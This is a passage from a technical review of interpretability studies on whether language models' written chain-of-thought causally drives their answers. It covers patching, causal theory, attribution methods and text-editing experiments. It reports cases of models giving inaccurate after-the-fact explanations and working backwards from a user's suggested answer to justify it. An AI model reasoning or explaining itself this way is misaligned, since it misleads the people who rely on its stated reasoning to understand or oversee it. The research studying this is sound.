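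The 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without it. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led the answer-only run to the right answer, including all but six of those the model had originally got wrong with reasoning.

That figure is less impressive given how many patches the researchers tried. They patched every reasoning token at every other layer, nearly 3,000 patches for a typical problem. An individual patch succeeded about 18% to 33% of the time, depending on the layer. When they replaced the states in successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% of those patches still led to the right answer.

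The success rate depended heavily on what the model wrote after the patch. The model was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning despite the instruction not to, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just an answer, which was hardly better than with no patch. Patching succeeded more often with states from verbs than with states from the results of calculations (41.8% against 19.2%), and more often with states from the first quarter of the reasoning than with states from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%).

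Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that early tokens and ordinary words hold richer information about how to solve the problem. But many of the patches may have carried over the instruction to reason step by step, which was in the prompt of the run they came from. If the patched states had contained a finished solution, those from late in the reasoning should have worked better. Patching in states from the reasoning for a different problem would be a useful control. If those worked nearly as well, the states would mostly be carrying the instruction.

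Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the experiment to 25 tasks, using three late layers. On average, 17% of the Llama model's reasoning states and 28% of a Qwen model's led to the right answer. For each question, the researchers averaged the states that had worked, subtracted half the average of those that hadn't, and turned the last state of the answer-only prompt to point in the resulting direction. This raised the Llama model's average accuracy from 46% to 85%, using 19 tokens per question. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it averaged 69% and used 197 tokens per question.

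However, the researchers had to know the correct answer to sort the states. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement. The experiment shows that changing one hidden state is often enough to lead the model to the right answer. It doesn't establish that the model could find this change by itself, and neither study tests whether the answer in the original run depended on the patched states.

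### Tracing the path to an answer

A patching experiment starts with a guess about which states matter. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues instead tried to trace the steps between prompt and output in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers trained a replacement for part of the network. The replacement has 30 million units, called features, which tend to respond to something people can recognise, such as a sum whose last digit is 5. An attribution graph shows which features increased or decreased the activity of others on a particular prompt, and includes error terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. Because the graph describes the replacement, the researchers treat it as a set of hypotheses, which they test by suppressing or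 swapping features in the original model.

In one case, researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The graph contained two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum at around 92 and one that computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

This explanation came after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer. It also appears to be inaccurate. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add. They tested the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 in a different setting, where the model had to predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Swapping it for the feature that adds two 9s changed the predicted year from 1995 to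 1998, so the feature affects the model's arithmetic.

In another case, the model had to work out cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the prompt said the user had got 4. The model can't compute this cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8 for the cosine. According to the graph, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. The model could compute the square root of 0.64, and on that problem it gave the correct answer whatever the prompt suggested.

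So the suggested answer shaped the reasoning that came before the model's own answer. The written 0.8 may still have been a cause of the final 4, since 5 × 0.8 is 4, and an editing test might show that the answer depends on it. The graph adds evidence about where the 0.8 came from, which editing it would not reveal.

The method gave satisfying results on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published cases are successes. In the cosine example, they also had a clear idea of what they expected to find. The graph takes the original model's attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to the hint. In a version without a hint, the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. The researchers think the model was guessing, but acknowledge that the graph could have missed something.

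### What a patch carries and what it leaves behind

The hidden state at a written number can contain much more than the number, as the summaries in the Microsoft experiment carried an unrelated five-digit code. In the lookup study, the saved states came from a run whose prompt had a different fact, so the patch may have carried that fact along with the written name. A flip to target therefore shows that something at that position affected the answer, but not that the name did.

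A researcher can separate the effect of the written word from the effect of anything else held at its position by choosing which other run to take the state from. If the two runs have the same prompt and differ only in one written word, as in the 68 and 78 example, any difference between the saved states comes from that word. To test for other information, the researcher can keep the word the same and change what led to it, for example by taking the state at the 68 from "34 × 2 = 68". If the answer changes, the position must have held something besides the written number.

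The choice of layer also affects what a patch tests. Before the first layer, the hidden state depends only on the token and its position, so replacing it is the same as editing the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane acknowledge that patching early layers is close to editing the text, which is why their main result is for layer 8. At high layers, later positions may already contain the relevant information from the original state, so replacing that state may have little effect. The useful range lies in between and varies by model. In the smaller of the two models they tested, the effect disappeared between layers 12 and 16 of 28.

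When two texts differ in length, it is also unclear which positions correspond. The lookup study kept names to three tokens or fewer and aligned them at their last token, cutting off any excess. This is harder with long reasoning, because one run may contain words, such as "wait, let me check that", that have no natural counterpart in the other.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that replacing every state in a layer has the same effect as replacing the whole input, provided that the inputs have the same length and their positions correspond. This isn't guaranteed when only one position's state is replaced, because the network also uses the states at other positions. In one example, two words expressed the opinion in a movie review. Replacing the state at either word alone shifted the model's output about half as far as replacing the whole layer.

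The effect of a patch can also fade as the model keeps writing. After a patch at the 68, the model might start adding 78, then work out 17 × 4 again from the question and still end at 408. A researcher who checked only the final answer would miss the patch's effect on the next few tokens.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) argues that standard patching acts at one fixed position, although reasoning unfolds over many. Its method patches all the tokens in the reasoning and, because results for single tokens are noisy, averages them by part of speech. Averaging makes the estimates steadier, but it can hide the effect of the one noun or number that mattered.

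### States the model would not produce

Patching may create a state that the model never produces by itself. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and every natural state lies within a distance of 1 from the origin. Taking the first number from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside that range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods of changing hidden states produced states outside the model's natural range.

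Departures from a network's natural states are sometimes harmless because the rest of the network ignores the difference, but they can also mislead researchers. Grant and colleagues built a three-unit network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit but never the third, and B inputs activate none of them. When the researchers shifted the B inputs by the average difference between the classes, the network classified them as A, which looks like a successful patch. But one of the two B inputs was classified as A only because the third unit had switched on. When they moved the patched state back into the natural range for A, the effect disappeared.

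A patch can also look harmless in one context and change the output in another. As a partial remedy, the researchers add a penalty to the search for a patch, which keeps patched states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced departures from natural states without making the patches less accurate. The researchers caution that the penalty lowers the risk of activating unnatural paths but does not remove it.

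Copying a whole hidden state avoids mixing numbers from different states, but it can still put the state in surroundings it would not have in an ordinary run. After the patch in the multiplication example, one position contains a 68 in its lower layers and a 78 in its upper ones. In the Mehrafarin experiments, a state from the middle of some reasoning sits at the end of a prompt that forbids reasoning.

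Patching only part of a state raises a further problem. Researchers often look for a direction, a particular combination of the numbers in a hidden state, and replace only the component along it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that such a patch can change the output by activating a dormant path, which normally has no effect on it.

For example, suppose a state again has two numbers. The first differs between two prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it. Changing the second would change the output, but it is zero for both prompts. The state is (2, 0) for prompt A and (0, 0) for prompt B. Copying the whole state from A into B doesn't change the output, because the second number stays at zero. But patching only along the diagonal, which weights the two numbers equally, gives (1, 1), and the output changes because the second number is no longer zero. The diagonal therefore appears to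 carry the difference between the prompts to the output, although neither number does so in a normal run.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report an example in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In a typical sentence from the task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to name Mary as the recipient. A direction in one part of the network seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this part contributed very little to the task. They think the illusion is less likely with directions in the main hidden state, which all later layers read.

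In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks represent information. They also criticise the test for an illusion, which compares patching along a direction with patching along only the part of it that the next layer reads. Under this test, a much smaller effect from that part is a sign of an illusion.

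They applied the test to a toy network that copies its input, taken from the original paper. Makelov and colleagues had described one direction in this network as genuine. When the input changed from 1 to 5, patching along this direction gave the correct output of 5, but patching along only the part of it that the next layer reads gave 1.8. The test would therefore reject a direction that both sides accept.

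Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. The patches in question made the model switch to the intended name in at most 4.2% of cases, although it does the task correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the patches shifted the model's preference between the two names.

The reply is convincing about the test and casts doubt on the strength of the GPT-2 example. The arithmetic still holds in the two-number case, where patching the diagonal changes the output but copying the whole state does not.

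Tanyel and Ayvaz generalize that comparison, recommending that any learned direction be checked against a patch of the whole state at the same place. In one example, a learned direction moved the model's output three times as far as replacing the whole input did. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. Most of the excess came from the usual training method, which rewards a larger effect, and disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input.

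The lookup study and the first Mehrafarin study copied whole hidden states, so a learned direction can't have inflated their results. The directions in the 25-task study could more easily have inflated its results, because Mehrafarin and Konstas built them from states they had already found to produce the right answer.

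## Several sufficient causes and chains that do not carry through

In experiments on reasoning text, the model often gives the same answer after a researcher deletes or changes the text. This does not show that the text had no effect. The text may have produced the original answer, and something else may have produced the same answer once the text was deleted or changed.

### Two rocks and one bottle

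Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either of them hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle, so by the simplest counterfactual test, neither throw caused it to break. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defines it as an event having several independently sufficient causes, and holds that each of them still played a causal role.

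In another version, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. The bottle would again have broken without Suzy's throw, but here most people are sure that Suzy broke it and Billy didn't. This is called pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect before a backup can.

Suppose a model writes out the steps for 17 × 24 and answers 408, but would have recalled 408 without them. The table shows what happens when a researcher removes the written steps, the model's ability to recall the product, or both.

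| Written steps | Internal recall | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Available | 408 |
| Removed | Available | 408 |
| Available | Removed | 408 |
| Removed | Removed | Something else |

Removing either source alone does not change the answer. A researcher who only deletes the text sees the first two rows and may conclude that the text had no effect. Someone who could switch off only the recall would see the first and third rows and might conclude the same about the recall. Together, these conclusions would leave the answer with no cause.

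The table also doesn't establish what happened in the original run. The model may have used the text and the recalled value together, which would be overdetermination. It may have used only the text, with recall as a backup, or recalled the answer and ignored the text. All three possibilities give the same four rows. Backups can also occur in the generated text, as when a researcher deletes an idea and the model writes it again.

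### A mistake that leads to the right answer

On Lewis's account, a chain of dependences is enough for causation, so causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The philosopher Ned Hall gave a well-known counterexample, which Mueller (2024) retells in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but it seems wrong to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive.

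In reasoning text, the final answer often depends on a step that depends on an earlier step, without depending on the earlier step itself. Suppose a model calculating 17 × 24 writes "17 × 4 = 78", then "wait, that should be 68", and answers 408. It would not have written the correction if it hadn't made the mistake. Once it had made the mistake, it would have answered 418 without the correction. But it would also have answered 408 if it had never made the mistake.

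The chain fails because the 78 both pushes the model towards 418 and prompts the correction that prevents that answer. Mueller reports conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which dependence always carries through. One set requires the middle event to lie on every path from the first event to the last, and the first event to be able to produce every possible value of the middle one. The correction doesn't meet the first requirement because the 78 can also affect the answer by a path that bypasses it.

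If one experiment shows that sentence 5 affected sentence 20, and another shows that sentence 20 affected the answer, it doesn't follow that sentence 5 affected the answer. Measuring the size of each effect doesn't solve this, because both effects could be large while sentence 5 had almost no effect on the answer.

### What tests of single components miss

Mueller argues that these two problems bias research on the inside of neural networks in predictable ways. Many studies disable one component at a time and select those whose removal changes the output. If either of two neurons alone can push a third almost to its maximum, disabling one makes little difference, so the study misses both. Mueller objects to missing even a few components to keep the search manageable, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The missing components would then not be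 a random sample.

When a causal chain doesn't carry through to the final output, researchers who keep only the components that affect that output can lose the ones that explain how the model built up an intermediate result. For example, an earlier study of Pythia 70M, a very small model, had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but not what activated it. Mueller looked for what affected that feature, rather than what affected the output. He found features that respond to particular numbers, which feed into features that respond to lists of numbers and then into features that respond to increasing sequences.

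He recommends keeping some of these local links, but treating each as a claim only about the two components it connects. To find redundant causes, he suggests activating components where they are normally inactive as well as disabling them, using more varied data, and searching over groups of components. Researchers could first try these methods on toy networks with built-in redundancy. He still thinks counterfactual tests are the most practical approach for neural networks, because researchers can easily run them.

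Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated strict, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components favour the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one has at least some effect. The evidence for pre-emption seemed better, and much of it came from a study at Google DeepMind.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that tested factual knowledge, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original answer. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late layers that normally suppress the most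 likely answer also suppressed it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

Mueller says that in cases of pre-emption, simple tests would still find the main cause and miss only the backup. This is right when the backup is partial, as it was here, although the tests would greatly understate the main cause's effect. If the backup could fully replace the main cause, the tests would miss both.

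*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes that the compensating parts are counterweights that already oppose the main signal in normal runs, rather than backups. Suppose the main component adds 5 to an answer's score, other components add 3, and a counterweight subtracts 2 in response to the main component, for a total of 6. Disabling the main component also removes the counterweight's subtraction, so the total falls to 3. The score drops by only 3, not the 5 that the main component contributed, even though no other component has replaced it.

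To test this, they weakened the main signal by degrees in four models that were judging statements true or false. A backup that switches on when the signal fails should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight should change in proportion to the signal. Of 81 units downstream of the signal, 68 responded reliably and linearly, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the signal. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, they found that layers partly reverse what the previous layer added, even when nothing has been disabled.

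If Ahmad and colleagues are right, much of what has been taken as evidence for pre-emption inside models is evidence of opposing effects. That doesn't make removal tests more reliable, because the fall in the output still understates the component's effect. None of these studies tests whether a model has a backup for its written reasoning.

### Holding the backup in place

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that produced an output is responsible for it, or the layers that would have compensated, and suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation might help. Halpern and Pearl defined what it takes for one event to have caused another in a particular case. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) informally describes the idea as asking whether the effect would depend on the cause if one could ignore the backup process.

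*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses Halpern's later version of the definition. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it while some chosen set of other facts stayed as they actually were. The cause must also contain nothing unnecessary.

Let W be 1 if the written steps are present, R be 1 if the model recalls the product during the run, and A be 1 if it answers 408. If the model recalls the product only when the steps are missing, then

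$$R = 1 - W, \qquad A = \max(W, R)$$

In the actual run, W = 1, R = 0 and A = 1. Deleting the steps sets W to 0, which makes R equal to 1, so the answer is still 408. But if R stays at its actual value of 0 when W becomes 0, A becomes 0, so the written steps caused the answer.

If the model recalled the product anyway, R is 1 in the actual run. With R held at 1, the answer is 408 with or without the steps, so the steps alone are not a cause under the modified definition. The steps and the recall together are a cause, because the answer changes only if both are removed. The original definition also lets the investigator set other facts to values they did not actually have, within limits. Switching off the recall makes the answer depend on the steps, so under this definition the steps are a cause by themselves.

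The modified definition also handles the corrected mistake. If the mistake stays, removing the correction changes the answer to 418, so the correction caused the right answer. Removing the mistake leaves the answer at 408 whether or not the correction stays, so the mistake didn't cause the right answer. But the mistake did cause the correction, so anyone who accepts these verdicts must reject the idea that causation is always transitive.

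Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran a test very close to this one inside GPT-2, on the task where the model must name Mary as the person who receives a drink. Three attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, contribute much of the model's preference for the right name. Disabling all three lowered that preference by only 0.28, from 2.57. When the researchers also kept the outputs of the heads they had identified as backups fixed at their original values, the preference fell sharply.

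The main drawback is that the researcher has to know what the backup is and what it was doing in the original run. Gong and colleagues could check their results against earlier work that had mapped the circuit. For the multiplication example, someone would have to find the hidden states that recall the product and establish whether the model was using them, which a probe that detects 408 would not show. The test also involves removing the steps while keeping the recall inactive, a combination that, by assumption, never occurs in this model's ordinary runs.

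### Removing several things together

Joint removal is simpler, since it doesn't require knowing what the backup was doing in the original run. It corresponds to the last row of the truth table, the only one in which the answer changes. Gong and colleagues found that disabling the three main heads together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of disabling each head alone. Tests of one head at a time could not have predicted this. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every such test on the intact model.

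The method is to disable the main heads first and then look for components whose removal now matters more than before. This ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The 1.9 figure doesn't show whether the heads are backups or counterweights, because a head that stops opposing the answer and starts supporting it would also matter more after the main heads were gone.

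The same approach could work on text. A researcher could delete "17 × 20 = 340" along with every later line from which the model could recover it. Choosing the group is hard because a text with 30 steps has about a billion possible subsets. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset, but only within groups of neurons that a researcher would already have singled out. Removing a group together also doesn't show which member produced the answer. If 408 disappears only when both the steps and the recall are gone, either or both could have produced it.

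### Dividing the credit

Another response is to give each source a share. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, adds the sources one at a time, records how much each changes the result when it joins, and averages over all possible orders. With n sources, and v(S) for the result when only the sources in S are present, source i receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

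For the truth table, let v be 1 if the answer is 408 and 0 otherwise. Whichever of the text and the recall is added first raises v from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each contributes one half.

*Compositional RL* (2026) lists four requirements that only the Shapley value satisfies, one of which is that interchangeable contributors receive equal credit. Equal credit suits overdetermination but not pre-emption. The calculation uses only the truth table, which is the same in both cases, so the recall gets half the credit even if it never operated. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) notes more generally that Shapley values measure marginal contributions and don't identify the causes of a single event.

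Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, applied the rule to numbers in reasoning text. Gao first changed one number by up to 3 in GPT-4's solutions to school mathematics problems and had the model rewrite everything after it. The error did not carry through in 68% of the cases where the original answer was right. Of the problems that GPT-4 could solve only with reasoning, it still got 65% right after the change. This suggests that GPT-4 could often do without a particular number even when it needed the reasoning.

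Gao then blanked out combinations of numbers and measured how the probability of each later number changed. If a later number depends on a kind of vote among three matching numbers, changing one has little effect, but the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit. On one example sentence, credit was spread more widely in more capable models, from the equivalent of an even split among about 2.2 numbers for the weakest model to 3.1 for GPT-4. That is too little evidence for a general trend. Gao scored only numbers because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of items. The model's internal recall was not one of the items, so it could not receive credit.

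AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, requires much less computation. It divides the prompt and the reasoning into units, removes one at a time and records how the log probability of each later unit changes. It then fits a linear model in which each earlier unit raises or lowers that log probability by a fixed amount. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units.

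When either of two units is sufficient, removing them one at a time gives both a score of zero. If those were the only two units, adding a run with both removed would raise each score to one half, which is the Shapley value. The researchers tried a version that also removes random pairs. On school mathematics, their measure of how well the scores predict the language model's behaviour improved by less than 1%. This small gain doesn't show that redundancy is rare, because the version tests only 100 of the 4,950 pairs in a text with 100 units and would miss any particular redundant pair about 98% of the time. A linear model also can't exactly represent two units that are each sufficient. The researchers list the linear model and the one-at-a-time removals as limitations.

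### Damaging the text around a step

Instead of searching for the right pair, Zhao and colleagues damage all the earlier steps together in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, which measures each step's effect with the earlier numbers intact and again with them changed. Their score averages the sizes of the two effects on the probability of the original answer:

$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{damaged}}|\big)$$

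If a line only checks an earlier result of 408, the first effect could be zero and the second close to one. The score would then be about one half, whereas an ordinary removal test would give zero.

On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 30% of steps from a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% from a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. But they damaged the earlier text and left the question and the model's weights unchanged, so a step the model used may still score low if the model can work out the answer again from the question.

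They also removed low-scoring steps in bulk, which helps check for redundancy. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the Nemotron model's steps largely preserved its accuracy, so the model can't have relied much on those steps as backups for one another. But the higher-scoring steps and the question remained, and could have made up for the loss.

A high score can mislead in the opposite way. The check may have had no effect in the original run and score well only because it would have had one if the earlier line had been wrong. The score measures what a step can do across two situations, so it does not describe what the step did in the original run.

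### Erasing a step from the model's weights

All the tests on text leave the model's knowledge intact. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) remove some of that knowledge by retraining the model until it is less likely to produce the content of a given step. They then ask the altered model for its answer without any reasoning text. If the answer changes, the model probably used that knowledge to reach its original answer.

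They tested four small models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Erasing at least one step changed the model's answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and question set. In 12 of the 16 combinations, erasing changed the answer more often than adding a mistake to the text did, which suggests that models often have a second source for what they write. Some of the changes may be side effects, because erasing a step also changed about 0.5% to 5% of answers to other questions, and a text with several steps gives several chances for an accidental change.

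The method requires retraining the model separately for every step. Tutek and colleagues avoided arithmetic because it is harder to erase than facts, and they studied only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Even with these restrictions, an unchanged answer has several possible explanations. For example, the model may have had another valid way to reach it.

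The main test contains no reasoning text, so it can't establish that the text caused anything. It shows that the model's direct answer relied on knowledge that also appears in the text. To learn what the text contributes, a researcher could give the altered model the original steps and see whether the original answer returns. This would be the third row of the truth table, where the steps are available but the recall is not.

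## Tests that change the process they measure

A researcher who changes 68 to 78 in the model's text and gets 418 usually concludes that the model adds whatever number appears there. This assumes that the model treats the 78 as it would have treated its own 68. If the 78 looks wrong in context and this makes the model go back to the question, the experiment has measured that reaction along with the model's dependence on the text.

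### The stability assumption

Causal models build this assumption in. They divide a system into variables, each with a mechanism that sets its value from its direct causes. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives a formula for what happens when someone replaces the mechanism for one variable, $x_i$. In slightly simplified form, with $\text{pa}_j$ for the direct causes of $x_j$, it is

$$p_{do}(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \tilde{p}(x_i \mid \text{pa}_i)\prod_{j \ne i} p(x_j \mid \text{pa}_j)$$

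Only the first factor is new. Every other variable responds to its causes as it did before, a property called modularity. Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of interventions require modularity.

Editing a language model's text doesn't change its weights, so in one sense the test always leaves the process unchanged. But attention depends on the text, so after an edit the same network may take its next number from different positions. For example, a model that got 408 by adding 340 and 68 before the edit may compute its answer another way afterward.

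An edit may also not meet Woodward's conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sums up by calling a proper intervention "surgical". Changing 68 to 78 also makes the number disagree with the text around it, and that disagreement could affect the answer by itself.

### Editing three-digit sums

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, tested for such a reaction at Brown University. They asked gpt-oss-20b to add pairs of three-digit numbers, which it might be able to do with or without written steps. Its reasoning varied a little in format, so they put it into one standard form and made 256 versions that differed only in the numbers. For 111 + 435, the text adds 400 to 111 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. It then states the sum twice more before the final answer.

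The first experiment changed one number and looked at the next number the model produced. If 511 + 30 becomes 611 + 30, a model that adds the written numbers should write 641. Averaged over five steps, the model wrote the number implied by the edit 39.3% of the time. Even at the step where it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the edited sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one.

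These figures count only the most probable next number. The model often gave meaningful probability to both the original number and the implied one in the same run, so the 39.3% doesn't separate runs that used the text from runs that ignored it.

In the second experiment, the model could continue freely after the edit. Two people labelled 60 continuations, and a language model labelled all 3,072.

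| Continuation | What the model wrote | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | It pointed out the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow through | It carried the error into a wrong final answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | It added a step that made the error harmless | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Override | It reached a wrong sum, then gave the right one anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

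Kang and colleagues read the first two as signs that the model reasons with its text, and the last two as signs that it justifies an answer it already has. Override is the clearest case. In one run the steps for 148 + 753 came to 601, but the model then gave the correct sum, 901, which can't have come from those steps.

Recovery seems to be weaker evidence. In the researchers' example, an edit turned 252 + 175 into 252 + 500, and the model continued with "− 325". Subtracting 325 turns the 500 back into 175, a number in the question, so the model didn't need to know the total of 427 in advance. Corrections are also ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge. The model may have checked the addition in front of it or found a conflict with an answer it had already computed.

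The percentages are also rough. The 60 hand-labelled continuations came from only five sums. The language model's labels matched the human labels on 57 of them, but only after the researchers had adjusted its instructions using those same 60.

### Freezing the model's attention

The other two experiments tested the network's internals, mainly at the second addition, 511 + 30. Editing the 511 in the text at that step led the model to give the result implied by the edited number only 21.1% of the time.

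In the third experiment, Kang and colleagues patched in the hidden state from a run with different numbers, one layer at a time. Patches at layers 5 to 19 worked best, while earlier or later ones mostly left the original result in place. Late patches probably fail because information about the number has already reached later positions. For the early failures, the researchers propose that the first few layers compare the number with its surroundings and somehow mark it if it doesn't fit. A patch above those layers would carry no mark, because its state comes from a run where everything fit.

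Another possible explanation is that the patch succeeded because it carried extra information. The saved state came from a sum with a different second number, and by the middle layers it may have contained information about that whole sum.

The fourth experiment tested the reaction more directly. The researchers took 20 further sums, ran each with and without an edit, and saved the attention weights. Then they imposed the saved weights on the 256 edited texts. In the notation used earlier for attention,

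$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{\text{saved}}\, v_j^{\text{edited}}$$

The values $v_j$ still come from the edited text, so the changed number can affect the result. But the model can no longer shift its attention in response to the edit. The table includes further tests of the same step.

| What the researchers did | Implied result appeared |
|---|---|
| Changed the 511 in "511 + 30", attention free | 21.1% |
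| Same edit, attention frozen to patterns from unedited runs | 73.3% |
| Same edit, attention frozen to patterns from edited runs | 14.7% |
| Same edit, "doubt" direction subtracted | 56.6% |
| Changed only the earlier 511, in "111 + 400 = 511" | 9.4% |
| Changed both | 100% |

The 73.3% would be hard to interpret without the 14.7%, because freezing attention is a drastic change that might disrupt a model enough to make it use whichever number is nearest. The runs frozen to edited patterns went through the same procedure, with weights that also came from other sums. If freezing alone made the model rely on the changed number, the rate should have risen in those runs too, but it fell slightly. The gap of almost 59 points therefore comes from a difference between the two sets of patterns. For the same reason, Kang and colleagues didn't use each sum's own unedited pattern, because they couldn't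 then have separated the effect of the pattern from the effect of freezing.

The last row of the table may be the best evidence because that test doesn't alter the network. With both copies of the number changed, the text contains the false statement 111 + 400 = 611, while the question still implies 541. The model wrote 641 every time. So the model follows the two copies over the question when they agree, and mostly gives the original result when they disagree. Kang and colleagues infer that it usually gets that result from the question.

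This resembles the backup components in the Hydra experiments, except that a single mismatched number is enough to make the model switch to the other source. The switch also changes whether the written steps describe how the model got its result.

The "doubt" result is harder to interpret. The researchers took a direction that other work had linked to backtracking and subtracted it from the hidden state at the edited number. Subtracting random directions of similar size had no meaningful effect. However, the average difference between edited and unedited states had almost no component along the backtracking direction. Subtracting that direction may make the model rely more on any text, whether or not an edit changed the hidden state along it.

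Most of this evidence concerns one step of one task. Freezing to unedited patterns generally raised the rate at other steps too, but at one copying step both kinds of freezing lowered it. At the first addition, freezing to patterns from edited runs often made the model write seemingly random numbers. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and in gpt-oss-20b given different instructions, most steps either nearly always or hardly ever followed the edit.

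In the lookup study by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, the model usually followed an edited name even though the name contradicted the facts in the prompt, so models evidently don't always react strongly to edits. A strong reaction may require a second copy of the number nearby, or a question that the model can easily answer without the text.

### Reacting to an edit without reporting it

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four large open models could tell when someone had changed their reasoning. The researchers altered half of the reasoning texts and warned the models that this might have happened. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. On two of the three question sets, most results were no better than chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning.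 Without a warning, accuracy was at chance.

The models detected changes to other models' reasoning as well as changes to their own, so they were probably looking for anything odd and had no special knowledge of their own style. When Napa and colleagues told the models that one step had changed and asked which, the models located paraphrased or deleted steps in only a few percent of cases, but located irrelevant inserted steps in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases.

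A more extreme test comes from Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*. As 19 models wrote their answers, software replaced every "the" with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". Fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned a substitution. Cetoli also measured the surprisal of the tokens that followed, which is higher for tokens the model considered less likely:

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

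Surprisal rose in every model, and most in gpt-oss-20b, the model from the addition experiments. Only 13% of that model's replies remarked on the odd word, but 97% became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on it. Nonsense makes the next word harder to predict for any language model, so a rise in surprisal alone does not show that a model recognises tampering.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about harmless preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept questions where a model always chose the same option. Then they inserted text arguing for the other option into the model's own turn. They measured the model's reaction (whether it went back to its usual choice) separately from its report (whether it identified the text as foreign when asked).

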